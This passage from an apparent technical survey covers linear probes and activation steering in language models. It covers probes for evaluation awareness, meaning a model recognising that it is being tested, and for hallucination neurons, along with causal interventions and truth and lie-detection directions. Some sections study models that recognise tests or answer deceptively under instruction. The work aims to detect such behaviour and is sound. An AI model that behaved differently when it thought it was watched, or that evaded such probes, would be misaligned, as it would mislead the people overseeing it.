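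The resulting model added § to 99.7 percent of its answers on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, but to only 14.8 percent on WildChat and 5 percent on HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. The sign mainly shows that the model has recognized an exam-like question. When the system prompt said that the model was not being evaluated, the rate fell below 1 percent on every dataset.

Donnelly and colleagues then compared ten probes. They computed all of them on the original model, so that no probe could learn what § meant:

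- Four are differences of means between prompts that announce a test and prompts that don't. One uses the 16 pairs from the Heidari study, another uses four of those pairs, and two use a single pair each.
- Six come from reasoning in which the original model remarked that a question looked like a test, that the user meant to test it, or either. For each of these, the researchers fitted a difference of means and a trained classifier.

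Each probe had to separate prompts that led to § from prompts that didn't, within a single dataset. This is a fairer test than separating MASK from WildChat, because the prompts share a source. The table gives the AUROC just before the model starts reasoning, for the 16 prompt pairs and for the best probe, a difference of means on remarks of either kind.

| Dataset | 16 prompt pairs | Remarks in reasoning |
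|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 0.477 | 0.794 |
| BBH (reasoning puzzles) | 0.931 | 0.850 |
| EvalAwareBench (harmful requests with test clues) | 0.494 | 0.512 |
| Triggers (agent tasks with test clues) | 0.443 | 0.527 |
| Median | 0.485 | 0.661 |

Even the best median is unimpressive, because twelve neutral directions that Donnelly and colleagues put through the same layer selection had a 95th-percentile score of 0.692. The high scores on BBH are also misleading, because its prompts begin with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicts § with an AUROC of 0.973. At the start of the reasoning, where the selection procedure had picked a different layer, the score of the 16 pairs on BBH fell from 0.931 to 0.427.

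The setup may partly explain the failure. Fine-tuning could have changed how the model represents tests, and the model may sometimes recognise a test only after the point where the probes read its activations. The direction from the 16 pairs was still the most effective one for steering how often § appeared.

The disagreement on WildChat is the most informative result for writing contrast pairs. Prompts that announce a test may give a direction for being told about a test, and the model may represent inferring a test from clues differently. Pairs should therefore include cases where clues suggest a test but the prompt doesn't announce one, and both groups should contain exam formats and ordinary chat. It is better to label texts by whether the model recognised a test than by where the prompt came from. It also makes sense to compare how directions from several sets of pairs score the same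 texts.

### Sparse probes and "hallucination neurons"

Researchers who want to find which neurons carry a concept, as well as detect it, often use a sparse probe. Its training penalises the sum of the absolute weights (an L1 penalty), which sets most weights to exactly zero. Gao and colleagues used this method in 2025 to identify a small set of "hallucination neurons" whose activity predicts whether a model's answer is false.

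Probes with an L1 penalty have a known weakness when neurons are correlated. Suppose two neurons always have the same value, so the probe works equally well with weights (1, 0), (0, 1) or (0.5, 0.5). The L1 penalty is 1 in all three cases, so small chance variations in the data determine which neuron gets the weight. A penalty on the squared weights (L2) is 1 for the first two cases and 0.5 for the third, so it spreads the weight across both neurons.

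Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, tested how much this matters. They had Gemma 3 4B answer each question ten times and kept only questions it always got right or always got wrong. The sparse probe chose between 4 and 10 of the model's 348,160 neurons, depending on the dataset and the run. Detection worked, with an AUROC of 0.811 on trivia, 0.974 on biomedical questions and 0.628 on web searches. The choice of neurons was much less reliable:

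- Of 22 selected neurons, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with a neuron the probe hadn't selected.
- Refitting on resampled data gave sets with an average overlap of 0.45 to 0.69, measured as the neurons in both sets divided by the neurons in either. Two sets of eight that share five neurons have an overlap of 5/11, or 0.45.
- With an L2 penalty, at most a quarter of the selected neurons were among the top-ranked ones, and on web searches none were.

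The sets of neurons selected for biomedical questions and for web searches did not overlap, yet the probe trained on web searches reached an AUROC of 0.809 on biomedical questions. Different sets of neurons can therefore support good detection, and a high AUROC does not show that the selected neurons are special. A researcher who wants to identify specific neurons should at least refit the probe on resampled data and check whether correlated neurons work as well.

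### A checklist for judging a probe

The false-alarm rates and the results on new kinds of text matter most for a monitor, while the tests with random directions and the comparison between sets of contrast texts matter more for a claim about how the model represents a concept.

1. **Definition.** Do the positive texts match the concept in the title? False statements alone can't train a deception detector.
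2. **Split.** Did the researchers keep the test texts, and any texts with the same setup, out of both training and layer selection?
3. **Words.** How well does a word-count classifier do on the same test? Look for a test on which it scores near 0.5.
4. **Items.** What recurs in both training and test texts, and how well can the probe learn random labels attached to it?
5. **Random directions.** What do directions with shuffled labels score after the same search over layers?
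6. **Hard negatives.** How many false alarms do they cause at the intended cut-off?
7. **New kinds of text.** What is the worst result, and does the direction ever reverse?
8. **Natural text.** Did the judges work without seeing the scores, and did they read more than the top passages?
9. **Unnamed cases.** Does the score rise when a situation implies the concept, and stay low when a text merely discusses it?
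10. **Wording.** How much do the direction and its scores change with a different set of contrast texts?
11. **Neurons.** If the paper names neurons, does the probe choose them again on resampled data?
12. **Release.** Are the texts, the directions and the code public? Noël found that choices the published descriptions left out, including which layers and tokens to use, accounted for 27.5 percent of the variation in evaluation-awareness scores.

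## Testing whether the model uses the direction

A direction can pass every test in the previous section and still have no effect on the model's output. Later layers multiply an activation by weight matrices, which respond strongly to some directions and hardly at all to others. A probe can use any direction in which the two groups of texts differ, including those with little or no effect on later layers.

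Suppose an activation has two numbers, $(x, y)$, and the concept $c$ is $+1$ or $-1$. The model's answer depends only on $x$, which equals $c$ plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. The other number, $y$, is exactly $0.01c$, but no later layer reads it. A probe that reads $y$ is always right, while one that reads $x$ is right 84 percent of the time. Training would therefore favour $y$, although changing $y$ never changes the answer. The researcher can't discover this by reading activations and has to change them while the model runs.

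### Three interventions

Let $v$ be a direction of length 1, and let $\mu$ be the average activation. Steering adds a multiple of the direction:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Removal sets the reading along the direction to its average. This is the version in *Steering the Language Axis* (2026):

$$h' = h - \big(v \cdot (h - \mu)\big)\, v$$

Swapping gives one text, the base, the reading of another text, the source:

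$$h' = h_{\text{base}} + (v \cdot h_{\text{source}} - v \cdot h_{\text{base}})\, v$$

Suppose the base has a reading of 2, the source has a reading of 5 and the average reading is 3. Steering with $\alpha = 4$ raises the base's reading to 6, removal sets it to 3, and swapping sets it to 5. The part of the base's activation at right angles to $v$ stays the same in all three cases.

Steering tests whether changing the activation along the direction is enough to change the output (sufficiency). Removal tests whether the output depends on the reading at that layer (necessity). Swapping tests whether the natural difference between two texts along the direction is enough to transfer the difference in their outputs. In the two-number example, all three interventions work along the difference of means, (2, 0.02), but fail along the probe's direction, (0, 1).

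A model may use a concept even when an intervention on it fails. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports that probes could detect whether a digit in an addition receives a carry, but that moving the activation along the probe's direction was not enough to control the answer. The experiment changed one token at one layer, so the model may have used carry information from other tokens or layers. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) suggests that steering along the difference of means also fails when that direction doesn't line up with the weights that turn activations into word scores.

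### When steering works for the wrong reason

A large enough push can change the output in a way that the model's own activations never would. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) measured this in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* using prompts whose worked examples had scrambled answers, such as "dog" paired with the Spanish for "cat". They steered with a function vector, which averages the outputs of selected attention heads on correct prompts. For reference, they replaced the last token's activation with the one from the correct prompt, at the chosen layer and every later one.

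Steering with the function vector produced 54 percent of the reference effect on a verb-tense task in Qwen and 82 percent on translation in Llama. But the vector was much longer than the typical difference between the activations for scrambled and correct prompts, 77 times as long in Qwen and 26 times in Llama. When scaled down to the length of that difference, it produced less than 2 percent of the effect. Replacing the whole activation at only the chosen layer also did almost nothing, so the steering didn't work by restoring the model's usual activation there.

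Shih and colleagues also describe an edit that a model does use. They fine-tuned models to write down a running state while following a list of moves, then changed the internal value of one state without changing the written text. In two versions of the task, the model applied the next move to the edited state 80 and 91 percent of the time, compared with about 2 percent for edits in random directions. When they changed the next move, the result changed accordingly. This is much stronger evidence that the model uses the edited value than a changed answer alone, because the effect of the same edit depended on the next move. Most concepts have no such exact rule, but a researcher can still check whether steering changes what should follow from the concept.

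Small changes to the activations also provide some evidence. In preliminary results on a research forum, one team rotated activations at an early layer of three models and measured how much a late layer changed. The directions came from thirty matched prompts per side and contrasted English with Mandarin, Python with Haskell, and male with female. Rotating towards these directions caused a large change at smaller angles than rotating towards random directions. This suggests that the models are especially sensitive to the contrast directions. However, the experiment measured the size of the change, not its meaning, and covered only three broad contrasts, so it doesn't show that a subtler direction represents the concept it is named after.

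### Fair comparisons and side effects

Steering with any direction may disturb the model, so the researcher should also steer with other directions of the same length for comparison. In Llama, Shih and colleagues' four comparison directions produced between −32 and 8 percent of the reference effect, compared with 82 percent for the function vector. In Qwen, three of the four produced 61 to 67 percent, more than the function vector did.

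Comparing the probe's direction with one random direction is not enough, because a random direction can also change the measured rate. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, a random direction lowered the rate by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points at two high strengths. The probe's direction still moved the rate by 18 to 34 points relative to the random one, but this comparison could have hidden a weaker effect.

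Two directions of equal length can also disturb the model by different amounts. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) instead adjusted the strength of each direction so that all of them changed the model's word probabilities on neutral text by the same amount. They measured this change with the KL divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different.

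They also found a weakness in the previous section's control, which flips the signs of pair differences at random. For a direction against sycophancy in Qwen3-14B, a quarter of the flipped directions had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the real one. Using more pairs doesn't automatically fix this, because random signs shrink the part along the real direction and the rest of the vector at the same rate, and rescaling to the original length restores both. Of 320 flipped directions, four had a larger effect than the real direction, and all four had a cosine similarity above 0.80 with it. The real direction had a larger effect than all 320 ordinary random directions. Researchers who use sign-flipping for steering or reading should therefore report how similar the flipped directions are to the real one.

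Steering can also produce the intended behaviour while damaging the model. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) steered four chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on seven behaviours. For each behaviour, Raj fixed the layer, chose the strength that worked best while keeping losses on three benchmarks within a set limit, and tested these settings on new questions. Only 9 of 24 settings kept both their effect and the model's abilities when the limit was one percentage point, compared with 40 of 55 when it was three points.

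Even the three-point settings had side effects outside the protected benchmarks. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell by 10.2 points on average, though the drop was statistically clear in only 14 of 56 conditions. Multiple-choice results also didn't always carry over to free text. For hallucination, steering in either direction raised the average free-text score from 1.86 to about 2.08 on a scale from 0 to 4.

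### What removal can miss

Removing the direction can leave the output unchanged even when the model uses the concept. Other parts of the network may take over: Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) note in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that some components become active only when something else fails. The activation may also carry the concept in other directions. In the two-number example, removing $y$ leaves all the information in $x$. The research group EleutherAI showed that neutralising the difference of means is necessary and sufficient to erase everything a linear probe could use to read a yes-or-no concept. Removing the direction given by a trained probe's weights does not guarantee this.

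A change in the output after removal can also be misleading, because the direction may contain a confound that the model uses. For example, if the direction mixes fear with night-time, removing it could change a story's ending only because the model lost information about the time of day. The formula above replaces the reading with its average because setting it to zero can push the activation far outside its usual range if the average is far from zero.

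*Decodability is Not Causality* tested which parts of a truth direction affect Gemma 2 9B's answers. It broke the direction down into sparse autoencoder features and removed some of them while the model, under instructions to deceive, answered "True" or "False". Removing features that ranked high both for the probe and for influence on the answer flipped up to 27 percent of answers. Removing the same number of features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6 percent, and removing random sets of that size flipped 1 percent. Every reply was still a valid "True" or "False", so garbled output can't explain the flips.

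The size of this gap is less certain than its sign. When the researchers chose the features using half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the rates were 12.2 and 8.5 percent. A gap is also unsurprising, because one set of features was chosen partly for its influence on the answer. Still, a feature's weight in a probe is a poor guide to how much it affects the output.

An independent researcher argues in a forum post that safety probes need a removal test, because developers often stop testing once a direction detects a behaviour and can steer it. In the post's tests of refusal and sycophancy in several open models, every direction could steer the behaviour, but removing the direction often failed to reduce it. For refusal in Gemma 2, removing the difference-of-means direction raised the refusal rate by 3 points. The researcher attributed this to a confound that varied within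 each group, took out the main direction of that variation, and recomputed the difference of means. Removing the new direction lowered the refusal rate by 17 points.

The removal test is worth adding, but this evidence for it is weak. The researcher chose the rule for selecting a version of the direction using the same data that the rule was then used to explain. The post also reports an AUROC of at least 0.91 for every direction, but its table lists one at 0.49. And if removal fails, later layers may have restored the missing information. Removal therefore complements steering but doesn't settle whether the model uses the direction.

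### How a swap can create its own effect

Swapping avoids readings that never occur naturally, but it can still produce an activation that neither text would. Makelov and colleagues describe an illusion that arises when a direction mixes two unrelated parts. Suppose an activation has two parts, $(x, y)$, and later layers do not use $x$, which is −1 for the base and 1 for the source. Changing $y$ would change the output, but $y$ is 0 for both texts. Swapping along $x$ alone or $y$ alone therefore leaves the output unchanged. Along $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, however, the readings are −0.71 and 0.71, and the swap changes the base activation from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). The output changes because $y$ is now 1, even though the model does not use the difference between the two texts.

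Replacing the whole activation exposes the illusion. It gives the base an activation of (1, 0), which has no effect because $y$ is still 0. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) recommend this whole-activation swap as a reference for any swap along a direction. The whole-activation swap involves no training, so it shows what the network itself passes on from that point.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains a direction so that swapping activations along it changes the output as intended. In six small models, a common form of DAS had a significantly larger effect than the whole-activation swap at 16,489 of the 18,221 places tested. Training DAS to match the effect of the whole-activation swap instead removed most of the excess. The difference of means, which is not trained, had 88 percent of the whole-activation effect, summed over all tasks but one. A larger effect from a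 trained direction is therefore not stronger evidence that the model uses that direction.

### A toy model and birth years

Emneby and colleagues used these interventions to test how the penalty on a probe's weights affects whether the model uses the probe's direction. They compared directions from probes with no penalty, ridge probes with a range of penalties, and DAS.

One test used a small four-layer transformer trained on sequences from a random process with three hidden states. To predict the next symbol well, the model has to estimate how likely each state is, and each estimate implies one correct prediction. The researchers fitted probes to the correct estimates, used the probes to push the activations towards new estimates, and compared the model's predictions with those the new estimates imply. The intervention loss is the average squared difference between the two.

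The other test used Llama-2-7B and 8,000 people born between 1900 and 1999. The prompts had the form "{name} was born in 19". An expected decade from 0 to 9 was calculated from the model's probabilities for the next digit. The researchers swapped readings between people at the name's last token in layer 8. If the base person was born in the 1920s and the source person in the 1980s, the expected decade should move from about 2 towards 8. Here the intervention loss is the average squared difference between the expected decade and the source's decade.

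| Model | Direction | Reading error | Intervention loss | Angle to DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy | No penalty | 0.0001 | 0.214 | 89.8° |
| Toy | Ridge | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 28.9° |
| Toy | DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 0° |
| Llama | No penalty | 0.067 | 13.7 | 84.7° |
| Llama | Ridge | 0.251 | 7.1 | 26.3° |
| Llama | DAS | 0.689 | 6.4 | 0° |

In both models, the probe with no penalty predicted the concept best, but intervening along its direction had almost no effect. In Llama, its intervention loss was 13.7, the same as with no intervention. For ridge, the table shows the probes with the lowest intervention loss. Their directions were much closer to the DAS directions than those of the unpenalized probes, even though each ridge probe was fitted only to predict the concept.

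As the ridge formula predicts, the unpenalised probes favoured directions in which the activations barely vary. In Llama, the variance was 0.021 along the unpenalised direction and 3.8 along the ridge direction, so a typical swap along the unpenalised direction moved the activation about a thirteenth as far. The ridge probe gave little weight to the direction of greatest variance, which had a variance of 25,570, so the penalty did not simply make the probe pick the direction that varied most.

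Directions that have no effect individually might still affect the output in combination, so Emneby and colleagues used DAS to search combinations of the 100 principal components with the largest weights in the unpenalised Llama probe. They found none that changed the output.

Testing on held-out data would have exposed the bad probe in only one of the models. In Llama, its reading error rose from 0.05 on training prompts to 0.38 on new ones, while the ridge probe's barely changed. In the toy model, the unpenalised probe read held-out sequences about ten times more accurately than the ridge probe, but its direction still had no effect. An intervention is therefore needed even when a probe is accurate on new data.

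The results support using a penalty, but they don't show that ridge regression finds the direction the model uses. The language-model evidence covers one model and one numerical concept, whereas most concept probes classify texts as yes or no. The researchers also used the same data to choose the penalty and measure its success. Control was far from complete, with a typical error (after taking square roots) of 2.7 decades with the ridge direction and 2.5 with DAS, compared with 3.7 without an effective intervention.

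DAS may also be an imperfect reference here. Emneby and colleagues trained it to reproduce the source's decade, and Tanyel and Ayvaz found that training DAS to produce the full change in the output can make it have a larger effect than swapping the whole activation. Swapping the whole activation at layer 8 would show how much of the remaining error any direction there could be expected to remove.

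### The worst-case case for the difference of means

Labels are often imperfect. A researcher may label common misconceptions as true, or the model may use a related concept instead of truth. EleutherAI asked which direction is safest to add when we don't know exactly how the model reads its own version of the concept.

We assume that the model reads the concept with a linear score, $\eta(h) = \beta \cdot h + \alpha$, where $\beta$ is unknown, and that this score predicts our labels at least slightly better than any constant guess. The loss must be convex and must never increase as the score moves towards the correct label, which is true of the usual classification losses.

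Let $d$ be the difference of means. The theorem starts by showing that $\beta \cdot d$ must be positive:

1. Suppose it isn't. Then the average score for texts with the concept is no higher than the average for texts without it.
2. Replace every score with its group's average. Because the loss is convex, this can't increase the average loss.
3. Replace both group averages with the overall average. This raises or preserves the score of the texts with the concept, and lowers or preserves the score of the others, so the loss again can't increase.
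4. Every text now has the same score, so a constant guess does at least as well as $\eta$. This contradicts the assumption.

Adding a unit vector $u$ to an activation changes the model's score by $\beta \cdot u$. If $u$ points along the difference of means $d$, the change is always positive, but for any other direction, some possible $\beta$ makes it negative. In this sense, $d$ is the optimal direction in the worst case. Suppose $d = (2, 0)$ and $\beta = (1, -5)$, which is allowed because $\beta \cdot d = 2$ is positive. Adding $u = (1, 0)$ raises the score by 1, but adding $u = (0.8, 0.6)$ changes it by $0.8 - 3 = -2.2$.

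The theorem guarantees the sign of the effect but no minimum size, because $\beta$ can be very short or almost at right angles to $d$. It also assumes that the model reads the concept linearly and that we know the true group averages. If the model doesn't use the concept, the theorem doesn't apply.

The push also may not be specific to the concept, because the guarantee covers every linear score that predicts the labels better than chance, including scores for confounds. If the frightening stories tend to happen at night, adding the difference of means will raise a score for night-time as well as one for fear. The guarantee makes this direction a reliable choice for steering with imperfect labels, but we can't tell from successful steering which of the two concepts caused the effect.

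### A protocol

1. **Compute several candidates.** At each of several layers, compute the difference of means and fit probes with a range of penalties.

2. **Choose the layer and penalty by intervention.** Swap readings between validation texts and choose the candidate whose outputs come closest to the correct ones. If no correct output is known, use the whole-activation swap as the target. Don't simply choose the largest effect, since that favours directions that exceed what the network itself produces.

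3. **Fix the choice and use new texts.** As in Raj's experiment, a poor result at this stage shouldn't lead to another round of selection on the same test.

4. **Report the size of the push.** Compare it with the typical activation length and with the natural difference between texts that have the concept and texts that don't. Include a push of natural size, even if it has no effect.

5. **Compare with random directions of equal length.** Beating all of 99 random directions gives a p-value of 0.01, whereas beating one shows very little. If possible, repeat the comparison with directions that disturb neutral text equally.

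6. **Try removal as well.** Set the reading to its average and report the change with a confidence interval. If steering works but removal doesn't, claim only that the direction can influence the output.

7. **Measure side effects.** Report fluency, accuracy on unrelated tasks and behaviour in free text at the same strength as the main result. Include tasks that played no part in choosing that strength.

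## Truth: the longest-studied case

Researchers have been proposing truth directions since 2022. Critics have shown that many of them fail, usually on a kind of text missing from the training data, and later work has fixed some of these failures.

### Contrast-consistent search

Burns and colleagues call their method contrast-consistent search (CCS). It needs pairs of texts but no labels, which suits truth because people often don't know which of two statements is true, and because human labels could teach a probe what people believe instead. After the normalisation step described earlier, which subtracts the average "Yes" and "No" activations, a linear probe turns the two versions of each question into $p^+$ and $p^-$, the probabilities that the "Yes" version and the "No" version are true. Training minimises the average over all pairs of

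$$\underbrace{\big[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big]^2}_{\text{consistency}} + \underbrace{\min(p^+, p^-)^2}_{\text{confidence}}$$

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that always answers 0.5 would meet this condition, so the confidence loss penalizes that answer. The table shows the losses for four invented pairs of probabilities.

| $p^+$ | $p^-$ | Consistency | Confidence | Total |
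|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

To answer the question, CCS averages $p^+$ and $1 - p^-$, which gives 0.85 ("Yes") in the top row and 0.15 ("No") in the bottom row. The two rows have the same loss, so the loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues reported whichever labelling was more accurate, so even a useless probe scores at least 50 percent.

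CCS's most promising result came from UnifiedQA, a question-answering model. When the prompt began with a series of wrongly answered questions, the model's own accuracy fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while CCS's accuracy rose from 82.1 to 83.8 percent. This is what we would hope for from a probe that reads a model's internal representation of what is true rather than its upcoming output. However, the wrong answers didn't mislead most of the other models, so the same test wasn't possible with them. CCS was also weak on GPT-J (61.7 percent), the only one of the six models with the decoder-only design of today's chatbots.

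### Why the losses don't single out truth

Swapping $p^+$ and $p^-$ for any one question reverses the answer without changing the loss, so swapping them for the right set of questions can produce any pattern of answers at the same loss. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove a version of this in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. For any yes-or-no property $h$ of the questions, such as whether a question has an even number of words, a probe with $p^+ = h$ and $p^- = 1 - h$ has a loss of zero.

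The theorem shows that such probes exist, but not that training will find them or that a linear probe can express them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, mainly on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, in which the task was to tell whether film reviews were positive. They added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, using the same word in both halves of a pair. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50 percent, and many CCS runs learned to tell the two words apart perfectly. A probe can satisfy the losses by detecting either "positive" with "Banana" or "negative" with "Shed", because exactly one half of each pair matches. The added word alone can't satisfy them, because it is the same in both halves.

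In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of Alice, a character described as an expert. CCS then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. This is a serious problem for finding what a model itself represents as true, since ordinary text is full of other people's opinions.

The objection still stands because it concerns the losses themselves. A larger model or a cleaner dataset may make truth the most prominent feature, but neither guarantees it.

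### Replies to the objection

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* tries to make the irrelevant features less prominent by sorting the activations into clusters and normalising each cluster separately. This reduces the influence of a feature that separates the clusters, as "Banana" might. The method made CCS more accurate in several settings, but it can't help with a misleading feature that doesn't form clusters.

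Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, asked why CCS works when it does. They found that the confidence loss does more than prevent answers of 0.5. When they prevented those answers in other ways and dropped the confidence loss, accuracy on statements about cities fell from 99 percent to between 67 and 77 percent. With the confidence loss alone, accuracy was 98 percent.

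Any direction along which activations barely vary has a low consistency loss, even if it doesn't contrast the two halves of a pair. Suppose the halves score 0.02 and 0.01 along one direction, and 3 and −2 along another. Only the second direction contrasts them. But the first gives probabilities of 0.505 and 0.503, which add up to almost exactly 1, so its consistency loss is about a hundredth of the second's. The confidence loss counteracts this by favouring directions with high variance, which also explains why CCS so easily picks out prominent features other than truth.

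Schouten and Bloem instead look for directions along which the sum of the two halves varies little compared with the activations themselves. They solve

$$(C^\top C - X^\top X)\, v = \lambda v$$

where each row of $C$ is the sum of a pair's two activations and the rows of $X$ are all the individual activations. The best direction has the most negative $\lambda$. Unlike CCS, this calculation has no random starting point. On one set of sentence pairs, the accuracy of CCS ranged from 49 to 90 percent across 30 starting points, while the new method gave 82 percent.

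The calculation also returns a list of directions, each with its own value of $\lambda$. If one value stands out, the pairs probably isolate a single feature. If several do, something else also differs between the halves of the pairs. This happened with COPA, a dataset that asks which of two events is the more likely cause or effect. The top direction distinguished pleasant events from unpleasant ones ("His guests were gracious" against "His guests went hungry"), and the next one identified the right answer with 70 percent accuracy. The values of $\lambda$ therefore indicated that the pairs were flawed, but the researchers still had to read examples and use labels to work out what each direction represented.

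*Polarity-aware CCS*, presented at the AAAI-26 conference, is a test for CCS probes and not an attempt to make them more accurate. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, pair a safe statement, such as "Women are effective leaders in many fields", with a harmful one, such as "Women are too emotional to lead". They add "Yes" and "No" to both, which gives four probabilities. Their contradiction index is

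$$p(\text{safe, Yes})\, p(\text{harmful, Yes}) + p(\text{safe, No})\, p(\text{harmful, No})$$

If the probe gives the "Yes" versions of two opposed claims 0.85 and 0.88, and the "No" versions 0.15 and 0.12, it classifies both claims as true, and the index is 0.77. If it gives the "Yes" versions 0.92 and 0.14, and the "No" versions 0.08 and 0.86, the index is 0.20.

Sadiekh and colleagues applied the test to 16 models and added a control that replaces the word "not" with a meaningless marker. This worsened the scores of models whose representations had seemed consistent, as expected if the probe had been responding to the negation. But a low contradiction index doesn't answer Farquhar and colleagues' objection, because a probe for whether a claim is socially acceptable would pass just as easily as a probe for whether the model believes it.

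### The word "not"

Probes trained with labels also had problems. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained small neural networks to classify statements about animals, cities, companies and other subjects as true or false. The networks also worked on subjects left out of training, which suggested they had found something general.

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt these probes on a LLaMA model with 33 billion parameters and tested them on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Depending on the layer, accuracy was 81 to 83 percent on scientific facts but only 37 to 41 percent on their negations. A probe that scores well below 50 percent is following something that tends to give the wrong answer on negated sentences, rather than guessing at random. Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies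 to the training set raised accuracy on the negated facts to only 53 to 60 percent.

CCS also failed on pairs made of a sentence and its negation, with an accuracy of 50 to 57 percent. In the last layer, the probe assigned an average probability of 0.97 to affirmative sentences and 0.04 to negated ones, so it had learned to detect "not". The normalisation step should have prevented this by making the average activations of the two groups equal, but the probe in this test had a hidden layer, so it could use the differences that remained.

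Levinstein and Herrmann also argue that better data won't fully solve the problem. To train a probe with labels, researchers need statements they can label with confidence. Among such statements, truth nearly coincides with being commonly believed, appearing in textbooks, being easy to verify online, and being socially acceptable to assert. If some labels are wrong, a probe for one of these properties may score higher than a probe for truth. Azaria and Mitchell's facts, for instance, include the common but mistaken claim that humans have five senses.

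Dropping the labels doesn't help, because logical consistency can't separate these properties from truth. The probability that a statement is true and has any given property, and the probability that it is false or lacks that property, add up to 1. "True and commonly believed" therefore passes the same consistency check as "true".

Even an accurate probe might not read the model's beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann compare such a probe to someone who forecasts share prices by reversing the tips of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle's advice, but the uncle doesn't believe them or act on them. Levinstein and Herrmann leave open whether language models have beliefs. They think that tracking the truth could help a model predict text, and that whether models do so is an empirical question.

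### Clean data and interventions

Marks and Tegmark responded with simpler data. Each of their main datasets has one template and one topic, such as the countries that cities are in, the meanings of Spanish words, or which of two numbers is larger. Other datasets negate these statements with "not" or join two of them with "and" or "or". Marks and Tegmark chose only statements that the models were very likely to understand, so that a failure would reflect the representation rather than missing knowledge.

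In the LLaMA-2 models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, probes often transferred between very different datasets. Probes trained only on "larger than" and "smaller than" number comparisons classified over 95 percent of the Spanish translations correctly. Including both kinds of comparison mattered. Marks and Tegmark suggest that a model also represents how closely two things are associated, as Beijing and China are. The association is present both in "Beijing is in China", which is true, and in "Beijing is not in China", which is false, so training on both kinds of sentence stops the probe from relying on it.

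They also checked whether their probes simply detected likely text. In the 70B model, the correlation between a statement's probability and its truth was 0.85 for affirmative statements about cities and −0.63 for negated ones. Where the correlation was negative, probes trained to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance at telling true statements from false ones, so the truth probes were not simply detecting likely text.

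*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trained a linear classifier using only the words and short phrases in the texts. The classifier scored close to chance on most of the truth datasets, which supports Marks and Tegmark. When trained on "larger than" and tested on "smaller than", it got every answer wrong, because the same numbers have opposite labels in the two datasets. On the same test, Marks and Tegmark's difference-of-means probe scored 7 percent on the 13B model and 55 percent on the 70B model, so it behaved almost like a wording classifier in the smaller model and was barely better than guessing in the larger one.

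To test whether the models use these directions, Marks and Tegmark asked the models to label Spanish translations as true or false. They added each direction to the activations at the end of false statements, scaled so that it would turn the average false training statement into the average true one. They scored the effect from 0, for no change, to 1, for treating false statements the same as true ones. For example, suppose the probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE" averages −0.6 for false statements and 0.6 for true ones, a difference of 1.2. If adding the direction raises the average for false statements to 0.42, the increase is 1.02, and the score is 1.02 / 1.2 = 0.85.

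| Training texts | Logistic regression, 13B | Difference of means, 13B | Difference of means, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.13 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Cities and negations | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| "Larger than" | 0.28 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.66 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.68 |

The directions from city names change how the models judge Spanish vocabulary, which is good evidence that the models use something these tasks share. It is harder to say whether that is truth, because a direction for likely text (bottom row) worked nearly as well, even though it can't reliably classify statements as true or false. Truth and probability have a correlation of 0.95 on the Spanish translations, so this test can hardly distinguish them. The reverse intervention, subtracting the direction from true statements, distinguishes them better. In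 the 70B model, it had an effect of only 0.27 for likely text, compared with 0.89 to 1.03 for the four truth sets.

Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that simple, uncontroversial statements can't separate truth from common belief, so the new data did not refute this part of Levinstein and Herrmann's argument.

### Two directions instead of one

The failure on negated statements has a neat geometric explanation. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, describe the activation for a statement on topic $i$ as

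$$h = \mu_i + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the topic's average activation, $\tau$ is $+1$ for true statements and $-1$ for false ones, and $p$ is $+1$ for affirmative statements and $-1$ for negated ones. The vector $t_G$ is a general truth direction. The vector $t_P$ points from false to true in affirmative statements and from true to false in negated ones.

A probe trained only on affirmative statements learns $t_G + t_P$. In negated statements, true and false differ by $2(t_G - t_P)$, so the gap that the probe sees is

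$$2\,(t_G + t_P) \cdot (t_G - t_P) = 2\,\big(\lVert t_G \rVert^2 - \lVert t_P \rVert^2\big)$$

The probe works on negations if $t_G$ is longer, does no better than chance if the two are equally long, and gets the answers backwards if $t_P$ is longer.

Bürger and colleagues fitted both vectors to affirmative and negated statements together. In LLaMA3-8B, the general direction separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98. It also worked on topics left out of training, on statements joined with "and" or "or", and on German translations. A classifier built on the two vectors was 94 percent accurate at detecting lies the model told in realistic scenarios.

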